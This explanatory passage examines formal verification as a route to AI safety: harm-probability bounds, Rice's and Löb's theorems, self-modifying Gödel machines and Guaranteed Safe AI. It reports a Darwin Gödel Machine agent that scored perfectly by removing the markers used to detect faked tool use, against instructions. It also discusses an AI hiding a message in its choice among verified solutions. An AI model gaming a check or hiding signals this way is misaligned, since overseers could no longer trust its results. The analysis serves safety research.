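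Local robustness is also weaker than it sounds, because it covers only one image at a time. A network that robustly mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign satisfies it unless the specification also names the right answer. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) addresses the more ambitious property of global robustness, which concerns all inputs at once. No useful classifier can satisfy this property taken literally, because its answer has to change somewhere between a picture of a cat and a picture of a dog.

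The claim "This model does not pursue a harmful goal" has no agreed formal statement. X would have to include every situation the model might meet. Y would have to separate harmful outputs from harmless ones, but the same command to delete files can be routine cleanup or sabotage, depending on what the files contain and what happens next. Stating that difference requires a description of harm in the world outside the network. Looking inside the network doesn't yet help, because nobody can say which patterns of parameters amount to a goal. The numerical measure in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* is perhaps the nearest thing to a formal definition, but somebody has to supply the utility function. A developer could use it to rule out particular harmful goals in particular environments, but not goals that nobody had listed.

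#### Bounding the probability of harm

One of several replies to this difficulty is to let a classifier decide what counts as harmful and then bound the probability of a harmful output. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) does this for a single fixed prompt. Language models choose each token partly at random, so the same prompt can produce many answers. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible answers of 100 tokens, far too many to find every harmful one and add up their probabilities.

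Sampling gives an upper bound. If n independent answers are all harmless, then with 99% confidence the probability of harm is at most

1 − 0.005^(1/n),

which is about 5.3/n. A thousand harmless answers give a bound of about 0.5%. Getting the bound down to one in a million takes about 5.3 million answers, all of them harmless, and a model that serves a billion requests could still produce a thousand harmful answers at that rate. The bound also depends on the settings. In one example from Nazeri and colleagues, the same model and prompt produced no harmful answers at a lower level of randomness and four at a higher one.

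Nazeri and colleagues mainly contribute a lower bound on the probability of harm that holds with certainty. Their algorithm steers the search towards harmful answers and adds up the probabilities of those it finds. If the model begins with "Sure" with probability 0.02 and then continues with a particular harmful sentence with probability 0.05, the probability of harm is at least 0.001, however the algorithm found that answer. This helps expose dangerous models, but a lower bound can only prove that a model is at least that dangerous. The evidence that it is safe still comes from sampling, and applies only to one prompt and the classifier's definition of harm. Earlier estimates over many prompts, such as those by Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton, carry no guarantee.

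#### Building networks that are easier to verify

Developers can also train a network so that proofs about it are easier. In certified training, the loss includes a bound, computed by interval propagation, on how badly the network could do anywhere in a small region around each training image. Training then favours parameters for which the bounds are tight. Ladner and colleagues give results for networks of this kind on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, with 10,000 test images each:

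| Largest change to each colour value | Network | Correct on the original image | Proved correct throughout the region |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Standard width | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| 2/255 | Wider | 85.4% | 60.3% |
| 8/255 | Standard width | 57.2% | 35.5% |
| 8/255 | Wider | 57.7% | 34.6% |

Ordinary networks classify more than 95% of these images correctly, so guaranteeing robustness to even tiny changes means a substantial loss of accuracy. The wider network for changes of 2/255 was more accurate but yielded fewer proofs, partly because 14% of the attempts timed out after 1,000 seconds. A company competing on capability would be reluctant to accept such a loss, and the proofs still establish only local robustness.

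An option that needs less computation is to verify a small filter instead of the large model. The sentence classifiers in the competition are filters of this kind. One detects when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine, so that a chatbot can answer honestly, and the other concerns medical questions. The verifiers settled all 1,080 problems, but 61% of the properties were false, even though the designers had trained the classifiers to be robust. The proofs also start from the numbers that a separate language model produces for each sentence, and they don't cover that model. It might turn a new rewording into numbers outside the region that the proof covers.

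#### Specifications about internal activity

A specification could refer to the network's internal activity, as the certificates for attention heads already do, instead of describing harmful outputs. Suppose interpretability researchers found a quantity inside a model that was large whenever the model was planning to deceive someone. "This quantity stays below 0.1 for every input in X" would then be a precise specification, and bound propagation could in principle prove it. This is probably the most promising reply for inner optimisers, because it doesn't require a list of everything they might do. But the proof would only be about the quantity, and researchers would have to find out by experiment whether a model could deceive someone while the quantity stayed low.

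## Undecidability and optimisers that modify themselves

Rice's theorem, published in 1953, implies that no program could check every other program for harmful behaviour, even if a developer could state precisely what counts as harmful. Some researchers have concluded from this that nobody can guarantee the safety of a superintelligent AI. Löb's theorem makes it hard for an AI to prove that its own successors are safe, so it bears on the argument's third premise, that the guarantee survives when the system modifies itself.

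### Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem concerns properties of a program's behaviour, rather than of its code. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no procedure can correctly determine, in finite time for every program, whether the program has it.

The proof relies on the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether a given program eventually stops on a given input. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure solves it in every case. If one did, somebody could write a program that runs the procedure on its own code, then loops for ever if the answer is "stops" and stops if the answer is "loops for ever", so the answer would be wrong.

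Suppose a procedure could detect whether any given program ever prints the letter A. To find out whether program T stops on input I, someone could write a new program that runs T on I without showing its output and then prints A. The new program prints A exactly when T stops on I, so the procedure would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. The same argument works for other properties of a program's behaviour if the new program, instead of printing A, behaves like a program that has the property. If a program that loops for ever without output already has the property, the new program behaves like one that lacks it.

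In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016; journal version 2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues apply the same construction to harm. Their program HaltHarm runs a program T on an input I in isolation and then harms people. It does harm exactly when T halts on I, so no procedure can tell whether any given program is harmful, since it would then solve the halting problem. They conclude that containing a superintelligence is impossible in principle, because such a machine could run any program.

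The theorem is correct, but the conclusion is too strong. Under the paper's definition, a machine is containable only if some control strategy blocks it when it would do harm and allows it otherwise. A cautious verifier that blocks every harmful program and some harmless ones would keep people safe without meeting this definition. Such a verifier is sound but not complete, and the theorem rules out only a verifier that always finishes and is both.

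Undecidability also doesn't prevent proofs about particular programs. Alfonseca and colleagues use the example of busy beavers, which are the programs of a given size that write the most symbols before stopping. In 2016 nobody knew which of the simple machines with five states was the busy beaver, because about 40 of them had not been shown to run for ever. In 2024 an online collaboration settled the remaining cases with a proof checked in Coq. The busy beaver is a machine that two programmers found in 1989, and it stops after 47,176,870 steps.

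### Building only programs that come with proofs

Omohundro, whose paper with Tegmark argued for having AI do the proving, replies that engineers don't need to verify arbitrary programs. They can design each system so that its safety is provable, and refuse to run anything without a proof. HaltHarm is no threat under this policy, because nobody would run it without a proof that T runs for ever.

This is a good answer to Rice's theorem. Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate it and reject it because a superintelligent machine would use a Turing-complete language (one that can express any computation) and take the state of the world as its input. But engineers have verified operating system code written in C, which is just as expressive. They had to restrict the programs they wrote, but they could do so in an unrestricted language. Using the state of the world as input is a more serious difficulty,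 though it has little to do with Rice's theorem.

The policy does exclude some safe programs. Linux, for example, lets users load small programs into the core of the operating system if a built-in verifier can establish that they will stop and will use only permitted memory. Until 2019 the verifier rejected every program with a loop, although most loops are harmless. Programmers had to write out the body of the loop once for each repetition instead.

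A small change to a program often makes it possible to verify. For example, a search that might run for ever is certain to stop if it has a limit of a billion steps, though it will sometimes stop just before it would have found the answer.

Other safe programs have no proof of safety at all in a given proof system. Suppose a program goes through every possible proof in some system T and deletes the user's files if it finds a proof that 0 = 1. If T is consistent, meaning that it never proves a contradiction, the program never deletes anything. But a proof of this in T would also prove that T is consistent, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out for any consistent system of this kind. The program has no practical use, but it shows that every such system has safe programs that can't be proved safe within it.

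For AI, the policy excludes much more. A single pass through a neural network always ends, so Rice's theorem doesn't apply, and verifying a pass through a ReLU network is NP-complete at worst. But an agent that runs a network in a loop, keeps notes, and writes and executes code can carry out any computation. Under the policy, every program the agent writes, including any new version of itself, needs a proof before it runs. Current coding agents routinely run code seconds after writing it, without any proof.

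### The Gödel machine

In 2003 Jürgen Schmidhuber described an AI that would apply such a policy to its own code. The machine in *Gödel Machines* may rewrite any part of itself, but only after it has proved that the rewrite is useful. It starts with three components:

- axioms that describe its hardware, its initial code and whatever its designers know about the environment;
- a utility function, which is the objective and can be anything the user chooses;
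- a proof searcher, which works systematically through possible proofs.

The machine adopts a rewrite when it finds a proof that

expected utility of switching now > expected utility of continuing to search.

The right-hand side includes the chance of finding a better rewrite later, so the machine adopts a rewrite only after proving that waiting would be worse. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), which restates the design, explains that this is why every adopted rewrite is globally optimal. A rewrite may even delete the proof searcher, according to Schmidhuber's short history of AI, *2006* (2007).

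For example, suppose a machine earns utility for quickly adding up the whole numbers from 1 to n, and at first adds them one at a time. It can prove by induction that the total is always n(n + 1)/2. When n is a million, the formula replaces about a million additions with three operations. If the axioms specify how long each operation takes, the machine may be able to prove that it should switch to the formula at once.

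Few improvements to a modern AI system are like this. A code-search tool will probably help a coding agent, but that depends on the agent's language model and its tasks, and nobody has axioms for either. A Gödel machine that can't prove a change is an improvement keeps its original code, however bad that code is.

Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Self-Improvement Problem* that some loss of this kind is unavoidable. They define a gate as any automatic procedure that always finishes and either accepts or rejects a proposed update. For every gate there is a candidate program that runs the gate on its own code, then performs badly if the gate accepts it and well if the gate rejects it. So every gate either accepts a program that is not an improvement or rejects one that is. A Lean proof accompanies the theorem. Letting the gate decide randomly, with a limited error rate, doesn't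 help, and hiding its code only makes the bad candidate harder to find.

If its axioms are true, a gate that requires proofs, like the Gödel machine's, accepts only real improvements. But Moser and colleagues show that it misses infinitely many others, because a program could list all the updates that have proofs but not all the real improvements. For safety, missing an improvement is better than accepting a change that isn't one, though a developer racing competitors may disagree.

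### Löb's theorem and trust in successors

A Gödel machine has a further problem when the proposed rewrite is itself a program that acts on proofs. Let T be a proof system such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, and let □φ be the statement "T proves φ", expressed in the language of T. Löb's theorem, as Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, states it, is that

if T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ.

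Löb's theorem shows that T can prove □φ → φ only when it can also prove φ. This is surprising because □φ → φ means only that φ is true if T proves it, which seems obvious.

The proof assumes Gödel's second theorem. Suppose T proves □φ → φ, and let T′ be T with the extra axiom "not φ". Then T′ proves that T does not prove φ. But if T does not prove φ, adding "not φ" to T can't produce a contradiction, and T′ can prove this. So T′ proves its own consistency, which by Gödel's theorem means that T′ is inconsistent. Since adding "not φ" to T produces a contradiction, T proves φ.

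Suppose an agent takes an action only if T proves the action safe. It is considering whether to build a faster successor that follows the same rule.

1. From the successor's code, the agent can prove that the successor will take an action b only if T proves "b is safe".
2. To conclude that b is safe, the agent needs the further step "if T proves that b is safe, then b is safe". It needs this for every b the successor might take.
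3. By Löb's theorem, T proves this step only for actions that T already proves safe.
4. If T proved the step for all actions, it would prove that every action is safe, including the dangerous ones.

The agent therefore can't approve the successor by a general argument, even though both use the same rule and proof system. It also can't check all the successor's actions beforehand, because an agent that could predict a smarter successor's actions in detail would already be as smart as the successor. MIRI's *New report* (2015) calls this the Vingean principle.

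*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* announced the 2013 paper in which Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this obstacle. They called an agent "tiling" if it approves building very similar agents, which produces a repeating pattern.

Real agents can search only for proofs up to some length, but this limit does not by itself avoid the theorem, because Andrew Critch has proved a version of it for proofs of limited length. Levine lists as an open problem how much longer the proof of φ may have to be than the proof of □φ → φ.

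### Ways round the obstacle

One simple solution is to give each successor a weaker proof system. Let T₁ be T with the added axiom that whatever T proves is true, let T₂ be T₁ with the same kind of axiom about T₁, and so on. An agent that uses T₅ can approve a successor that uses T₄, which can approve one that uses T₃. The fifth successor uses T and can't approve another successor this way. The designer must choose the number of generations at the start, and the agents become logically weaker as they become more capable in other ways.

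Benja Fallenstein found an endless sequence of systems in which each proves that the next is consistent. Consistency is enough to trust a system's proof of safety if "safe" means that every case passes a mechanical check. If a safety claim of this kind were false, some case would fail the check, and the system could prove that failure by calculation, so a consistent system couldn't also prove the claim. The construction relies on a clause in each system that would end the sequence if somebody found a contradiction in standard set theory. If set theory is consistent, the clause never takes effect. But each system is still weaker than the one before, and the clause has nothing to do with the agent's work.

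A designer could instead make the rule itself permanent. The agent may take an ordinary action only if T proves the action safe, and may build a successor only if the successor contains this whole rule. To check a successor, the agent has to prove that the successor's code contains the rule, but it doesn't have to prove that T is right. People who believe that T proves only true statements can then conclude that every action in the chain is safe, however many generations it has. They can have good reasons for that belief even though Löb's theorem prevents T from proving in general that its own theorems are true.

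This is probably the most useful of the solutions for a safety argument, since the developers are the ones who need the guarantee. But the rule cannot be changed, so no successor can adopt a stronger proof system or delete its proof searcher. This prevents the most ambitious kind of self-improvement.

Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities, because an agent can be 99.9% confident in its successor's proofs without proving that they are right. He didn't show that such agents would approve similar successors. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches results of this kind for agents that maximise expected utility.

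These agents need probabilities for mathematical statements that they haven't yet proved or disproved. One method, logical induction, treats the statements as shares and uses their prices as probabilities. It sets the prices so that no trader with limited computing power and limited risk can make unlimited profits. The theory is elegant, but it gives an agent confidence in a statement rather than a proof, and small chances of error accumulate. If each handover has an independent 0.1% chance of going wrong, a chain of 500 handovers has only about a 61% chance of going right.

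MIRI conceded in 2015 that real agents were unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on formal proofs, but it studied agents that did as the best available model of abstract reasoning. The systems that people have built since then do not base their behaviour entirely on formal proofs.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, dropped the proof requirement because they considered it impossible to meet in practice, and tested each rewrite instead. Their system is a coding agent, which consists of a Python program and a language model. The agent rewrites the program, including its tools and working methods, while the model's parameters stay fixed. The main experiments began with one simple agent and ran for 80 rounds, each of which went as follows:

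1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. It favours agents with high scores and few offspring, but every agent has some chance.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and adds it to a copy of its code.
3. The new agent attempts 10 coding tasks. On the SWE-bench test, agents that can still edit code attempt 50 more, and the most promising go on to a total of 200.
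4. The new agent joins the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scored lower than its parent.

The percentage of tasks solved rose considerably, and much of the gain carried over to other models and to a test that the agent had not practised on:

| Test | Where the agent evolved | Language model in the test | First agent | Best agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.0% | 50.0% |
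| SWE-bench | SWE-bench | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench | Polyglot | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.0% | 24.5% |
| Polyglot | Polyglot | o3-mini | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Polyglot | SWE-bench | o3-mini | 14.2% | 28.9% |

The improvements were mostly sensible engineering, such as replacing a piece of text in a file instead of overwriting the whole file, or making several attempts at a task and choosing the best. Two control versions did worse, one in which the original agent made all the modifications and one that kept only the latest working agent. The ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent include two that scored lower than their parents, so a gate that required a higher score at every step would have blocked that path.

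A run on SWE-bench took about two weeks. The agents couldn't change the procedure for choosing parents and keeping the archive. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Hyperagents and Gödel Agent relax this limit and can edit the procedure that modifies them. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides the search with a measure based on whole lineages of agents.

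#### Statistical guarantees

Many self-improving systems keep a rewrite whenever it scores higher than the current version on a fixed set of tasks. This is unreliable because scores are noisy. If two versions are equally good and ties are rare, the new one scores higher about half the time. In *Statistical Gödel Machines*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) therefore require a statistical certificate of improvement instead of a formal proof, and acknowledge that the guarantee is weaker.

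*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) introduces TRUST, a gate that decides whether to accept a rewrite. It works like a gambler betting on the new version. In a simplified version, the gambler starts with 1 unit, gains 50% whenever the new version solves a task that the old one fails, loses 50% in the opposite case, and keeps the same amount if they tie. If the new version is no better, the gambler can't expect to make money and has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 units. A gate that accepts the rewrite at 20 units needs at least eight wins. The full method adjusts the threshold from round to round and corrects for using the same tasks repeatedly.

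The theorem about TRUST limits the expected share of accepted rewrites that make the agent worse by at least a chosen tolerance. In tests with two language models on three benchmarks, an average of 45.59% of the updates the usual method accepted made the agent worse, compared with 2.78% for TRUST. Agents using TRUST also finished with higher average scores than those using the other gates.

This is a mathematical guarantee, but only about an average. With a limit of 5%, a run that accepts 100 rewrites could be expected to include up to five unacceptable ones, and even one might be disastrous. The proof also assumes that reusing tasks inflates the scores by no more than a set amount.

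#### Higher scores from worse agents

Even a test without noise can mislead. Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates in which the test score rises every time while the true performance falls. The test has a time limit, so it counts only quick successes. With six tasks, the series looks like this:

| Version | Quick successes | Slow successes | Failures | Test score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
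| Original | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| After 1 update | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| After 2 updates | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| After 3 updates | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Each update speeds up one task and ruins another. A gate that measures the test score without error accepts all three updates. Moser and colleagues recommend retesting occasionally with a longer limit, which would reveal this particular loss.

The Darwin Gödel Machine produced a cruder example. Its language model sometimes pretended to use a tool, inventing both the command and its result. Zhang and colleagues ran the system for 150 rounds to see whether it could fix this. Their code added markers to the record of every real tool use, and a hidden check looked for those markers in the model's own text, where they would indicate imitation. One agent scored 1.67 out of 2 by reducing the problem. Another got a perfect score after only two modifications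 by removing the markers, despite instructions to leave them alone.

A proof requirement would not have prevented this. Removing the markers did raise the score, so a Gödel machine with that score as its utility function could have proved the rewrite was an improvement and adopted it.

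## Specifying safety and modelling the world

The coding agent that removed the markers got a perfect score on a test that no longer measured anything. The fourth premise of the argument for relying on proofs is that developers can avoid this kind of failure, because their specification accurately defines safety and their world model accurately describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings.

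A safety proof needs a world model because most harm happens outside the program. A proof about a dam's control software might establish that the software never opens the floodgates by more than two metres. Whether that would flood a village depends on the river, the weather and the village's position, so a proof that the village stays dry needs a mathematical description of all three.

### Guaranteed safe AI

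The fullest proposal of this kind comes from Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. The 17 authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, as well as Tegmark and Omohundro. In their definition, a guaranteed safe AI system comes with a quantitative safety guarantee that rests on three components:

- a world model, which describes mathematically what could happen after each action;
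- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects in the terms of the world model;
- a verifier, which checks the AI system or its output against the specification, relative to the world model, and produces evidence that other people can check.

The AI can remain a black box. The verifier allows only the outputs it can verify to reach the world, which supporters call a gatekeeper arrangement. This avoids many of the difficulties with training algorithms and large networks, because the proof can be about a proposed action instead of the network that produced it.

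More formally, let π be the AI's policy, the rule by which it picks actions from what it has observed. A world model m takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. It returns a set because the modeller may not know which distribution is right. The specification gives each pair of a policy and a world model a number between 0 and 1. If that number is the highest probability of harm that m allows, and M is a stated set of world models, the guarantee is

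P(harm | π, m) ≤ ε for every m in M.

Suppose an AI plans a reservoir's releases for the next three days, and its plan leaves room for two days of heavy rain. The reservoir then overflows only if it rains heavily on all three days. In the world models, the chance of heavy rain is between 2% and 10% each day, whatever happened the day before. The probability of an overflow is therefore between 0.02³ (8 in a million) and 0.1³ (1 in 1,000), so the verifier can guarantee that it is at most 1 in 1,000.

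But storms often last for days. If heavy rain on one day raises the chance of heavy rain the next day to 50%, the risk may be as high as 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 2.5%, which is 25 times the proved bound. The proof contains no mistake, but M didn't include the real weather.

The modeller can fix this by allowing any chance up to 50% after a wet day. M then contains the real weather and a lot of weather that never happens, which makes it a sound overapproximation. The verifier now rejects the old plan, so the AI has to leave more room in the reservoir. If the modeller goes further and allows heavy rain every day, the best provable bound for that plan is 100%, which is true but useless. The main dispute about guaranteed safe AI is whether any M is both large enough to contain the truth and small enough to give a useful bound for the dangers people worry about most.

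### Grading the three components

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked. The three scales are separate, so entries in the same row of this table don't correspond to each other.

| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions are implicit in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
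| 1 | Trained black-box simulator | Human judges assess safety | Improvised tests |
| 2 | Learned causal models, tested against ones that people made | Ordinary language, interpreted by a black-box AI | Standard tests |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | Handwritten, for limited properties | Tests with randomly varied details |
| 4 | Proved to be a sound abstraction of physics | Logic that uses neural networks for some human concepts | Automated attacks that adapt to the system's outputs |
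| 5 | None; the property holds in all possible worlds | Written by AI in parts that people audit | Attacks that also use the system's internal states |
| 6 | | Handwritten, for comprehensive properties | A search that would cover every input if it ran for ever |
| 7 | | Everything people might want, in every context | The same search, starting where failures seem likeliest |
| 8 | | | The same, with a known limit on what remains unchecked |
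| 9 | | | A sound bound on the probability of failure |
| 10 | | | A sound bound with a proof short enough for people to read |

The scales ignore feasibility. A level 7 specification would be a complete account of human values, and nobody is close to writing one.

A level 5 world model means that the property holds whatever the world is like, so it isn't actually a model. The proofs about ACAS Xu's scores are of this kind. They can't show that two aircraft will never collide, because in some possible worlds the aircraft ignores the advice.

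Dalrymple and colleagues want a verifier at level 8 or above for strong guarantees. A level 6 search eventually converges on the right answer, but after a week it may still have missed a rare failure, and nobody can tell how much it has missed. They think level 9 is enough for formal proofs, since people can trust a small checking program without reading the proof.

A high grade on one scale can't make up for a low grade on another. For example, a level 10 proof that relies on a level 1 simulator guarantees only how the system behaves in the simulator, which may differ from how it behaves in the real world.

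Engineers already write world models by hand for aircraft controllers and similar systems. For something like an economy, Dalrymple and colleagues expect to need machine learning, perhaps with language models writing the world model as a program that people can read. Another option is Bayesian inference, which keeps many candidate models and weights them by how well they fit the data. Exact Bayesian inference usually takes too much computation, so a neural network might approximate it. The developer would then have to trust a trained network in situations its data didn't cover, which is the same problem the second premise has.

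### Writing the specification

Dalrymple and colleagues consider the requirement that a chatbot never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the person who receives it, so the specification needs a very detailed world model. A developer could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful, but they would need a reliable way to read a network's beliefs to check this.

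A measurable proxy is easier to specify. A health service might require that few of the chatbot's users end up in hospital within a week. The chatbot could meet this requirement by giving good advice, or by talking seriously ill people out of going to hospital. An AI that is better at planning needs a more accurate proxy.

Learning the specification from people's choices is also difficult, because different preferences can lead to the same choices. A commuter who always takes the bus may want to save money or may dislike driving. The difference matters to an AI deciding whether to buy the commuter a car, but the AI can't learn which reason is right by watching more of the same commute.

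Specifying the whole system is sometimes easier than specifying its parts. Nobody can define exactly which images contain a pedestrian, but "the car does not hit a pedestrian" is fairly precise once the world model includes the positions of cars and people. Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) adds that a safety specification needn't describe everything people want. It can mark some states as forbidden, and a separate specification can describe the task. The verifier then checks that the system reaches its goal without passing through a forbidden state.

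Dalrymple and colleagues also require that a specification have a limit at which it is completely satisfied. An AI that maximises an unbounded reward always has a reason to look for more, while a plan that fully meets a bounded specification leaves nothing further to gain. This advantage disappears if the developer asks an optimiser for the cheapest or fastest plan that meets the specification, which is what most customers would want.

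### The effect of model error

Suppose a verifier proves that the probability of harm is at most one in a million for every world model in M, and there is a 1% chance that M is wrong in a way that matters. If it is wrong, the proof gives no protection, and the probability of harm could be anything up to 1. The total risk is therefore at most

0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 0.010001,

or about 1%. Nearly all of this comes from the world model. A proof a thousand times stronger, with a bound of one in a billion, would still leave a risk of up to about 1%. Halving the chance of a wrong model would halve it.

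The actual risk may be lower, since a wrong model doesn't always lead to harm. If it does one time in ten, the total risk is about 0.1%. But the 1% is a judgement, and no proof can supply it. A Bayesian method can weight different models, but only those that somebody included.

Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for errors that accumulate over time. If the chance that the model goes wrong is at most ε at each step, a policy proved safe for n steps is actually safe with probability at least

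(1 − ε)ⁿ.

With ε at one in 10,000, this is 99% for 100 steps and 90% for 1,000. An agent that acts once a second takes 86,400 steps in a day, so the formula guarantees almost nothing over a full day.

Optimisation can make errors in the world model more dangerous. If 1,000 plans pass the verifier and the model leaves out a harmful side effect of one of them, a plan chosen at random has a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing harm. But leaving out a harmful side effect tends to raise a plan's score. If the harmful plan scores highest, a provably correct optimiser will pick it every time. So developers can't safely use the model's accuracy on ordinary plans to estimate how likely it is to be wrong about the plan the optimiser picks.

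Ammann discusses a related worry, that an AI could hide a message or some other dangerous effect in a solution that passes the checks. If 1,024 solutions pass, the AI's choice among them can carry 10 bits of information. Ammann proposes requiring a proof that the solution is unique, so that the AI can only give that solution or decline to answer, which conveys at most one bit. But many real tasks have thousands of acceptable solutions, and a rule that singles one out, such as taking the cheapest, requires a proof that all the others cost more.

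#### Monitors and backup controllers

Engineers can limit the damage from a wrong model by watching for observations that contradict it and switching to a simpler backup controller. In one such design, the black-box simplex architecture, the verifier checks only that the system will stay in a state from which the backup could bring it to safety over the next couple of steps, not that the AI will keep it safe indefinitely.

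For the reservoir, the AI could release any amount of water, provided that opening the gates fully tomorrow would still prevent an overflow. This needs a weather model that covers a day or two instead of a season. However, the system must switch to the backup before harm occurs, and the backup needs its own world model. The backup also helps only if harm builds up through states that the monitor can recognise. It would not help if an AI revealed a secret, because that harm happens in one step and cannot be undone.

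### Proofs as the only path

Tegmark and Omohundro make a stronger claim in *Provably safe systems*, whose subtitle calls such systems "the only path to controllable AGI". They would attach proofs to hardware as well as software. Proof-carrying code comes with a proof that it meets its specification, and provably compliant hardware would run only such code. What they call provable contracts would make devices such as drones and factory machines check formal rules before they act.

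Their example is a terrorist group that uses an AGI to design a virus, orders the DNA from a laboratory and spreads the virus with drones. Under their scheme, the design program would not produce a design without a proof that the design was safe for humans. The chips would not run an uncertified program, and neither the DNA synthesiser nor the drones would operate without a proof of safety. The attackers would have to get past all of these checks.

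Tegmark and Omohundro consider neural networks too messy to verify, so they expect the deployed programs to be ordinary code with proofs. Neural networks would discover useful algorithms, and AI would then rewrite them in this form. This would avoid having to verify a trillion parameters. But nobody has rewritten the abilities of a large language model as verifiable code, and it may not be possible.

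The argument that nothing else will work goes roughly as follows:

1. However intelligent an AI is, it can't prove a false theorem or do what is provably impossible.
2. Checking a proof is cheap, even if finding it took a superintelligence. One checker for a large body of mathematics is about 300 lines of Python.
3. If a system has no proof of safety, it very probably has a flaw, and a hostile AGI will find it.
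4. So only a system with a proof of safety is guaranteed to stay under control.

Computer security provides good evidence for step 3. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months, but users got round its safeguards within a day of its release. Testers can also miss a backdoor hidden with cryptography, however long they look.

Step 1 is true only relative to the axioms. An action that is provably impossible in a model of a chip may be possible on the chip. In Rowhammer attacks, for example, a program reads certain memory cells repeatedly until electrical interference changes the cells next to them, which can't happen in the usual digital model of memory.

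Step 3 is also too strong. Omohundro has defended it with Gödel's completeness theorem, arguing that any safety property that really holds has a proof. But the theorem guarantees proofs only for statements that hold in every world the axioms allow. A reservoir plan may be safe because the valley never gets three days of heavy rain in a row, and still have no proof because the axioms allow such weather.

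Even if all four steps are right, they show that a guarantee requires proof, which is nearly true by definition, but not that people need a guarantee. Passengers accept aircraft that are very safe without proof that they can't crash. Tegmark and Omohundro would reply that no superintelligence is trying to crash the aircraft, and the possibility of such an adversary is the best reason for wanting more than ordinary engineering.

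### Dickson's objections and the replies

In 2024 Andrew Dickson published a long critique of both proposals, arguing that formal verification would not produce strong guarantees against the major AI threats in the near term. Omohundro replied in the discussion that followed, and Ammann responded to many of the same points the next year.

#### Models of biology

Dickson argues that proofs are about symbols, and that nobody has a complete set of symbols for physics, chemistry or biology. Engineers verified software for the Perseverance rover's landing on Mars, but their proofs did not cover the landing itself, or even what would happen if a transistor failed. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an estimate that software accounts for about 20% of the risk. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate from about 50% to about 40%.

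One application Dalrymple and colleagues propose is an AI that verifies that the risk of harm from a given DNA sequence is below a set bound. Dickson thinks this would require simulating a virus in a human body for years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells.

Ammann replies that a sound overapproximation can be much simpler than a simulation. To show that a virus can't infect people, it would be enough to pair each protein the virus makes with each protein on the surface of human cells and show that no pair lets the virus in. Twenty viral proteins and 3,000 kinds of human surface protein would give 60,000 pairs, each in a tiny patch of membrane. The test would also reject some useful gene therapies, which is acceptable for a safety check.

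This is a good answer to the claim that a whole-body simulation is necessary. It still needs a model of protein binding with proven error limits, and some viruses enter cells using several proteins together. The specification is also much narrower than "harmless". A virus that destroyed the world's wheat would meet it, and Dickson notes that someone could insert a dangerous sequence directly into human cells. Ammann accepts that the full scheme, which includes stockpiling antibody designs, is too hard for now.

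Omohundro's reply is more modest. A biosafety board, rather than the synthesiser, would judge sequences and sign the ones it considered safe. The proof would establish only that the machine can't make a sequence without a valid signature. Such a proof needs almost no biology, and the lock would be well worth having, since anyone can buy a synthesiser without one. But the proof wouldn't help the board decide which sequences are safe.

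Omohundro also points out that engineers can prove things about a physical system without simulating it. A weight on a frictionless spring has energy

E = ½mv² + ½kx²,

where m is its mass, v its speed, k the stiffness of the spring and x the distance from rest. Because E never changes, x can never exceed √(2E/k). With an energy of 1 joule and a stiffness of 200 newtons per metre, the weight stays within 10 centimetres of its resting point for ever. One participant in the discussion doubted that minds built from neural networks would have any such neat simplification, and so far nobody has found one.

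#### Models of people and their software

Dickson finds society even harder to model than biology. A chatbot's answer may end up in a political speech or a stranger's inbox, and a real photograph shown out of context can mislead people. It isn't clear whose minds the model should include, or what would count as misinformation.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling each person as a set of possible behaviours, without probabilities, and requiring safety under all of them. This works if people can't do much damage. For example, a lift can be safe whichever buttons its passengers press. But suppose an AI writes advice for an engineer who can open a floodgate by hand. If the model allows every possible response to the advice, the engineer might open the gate at the worst moment, so no useful safety bound follows. If the model excludes that response, the proof assumes that the AI can't persuade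 the engineer to open the gate then.

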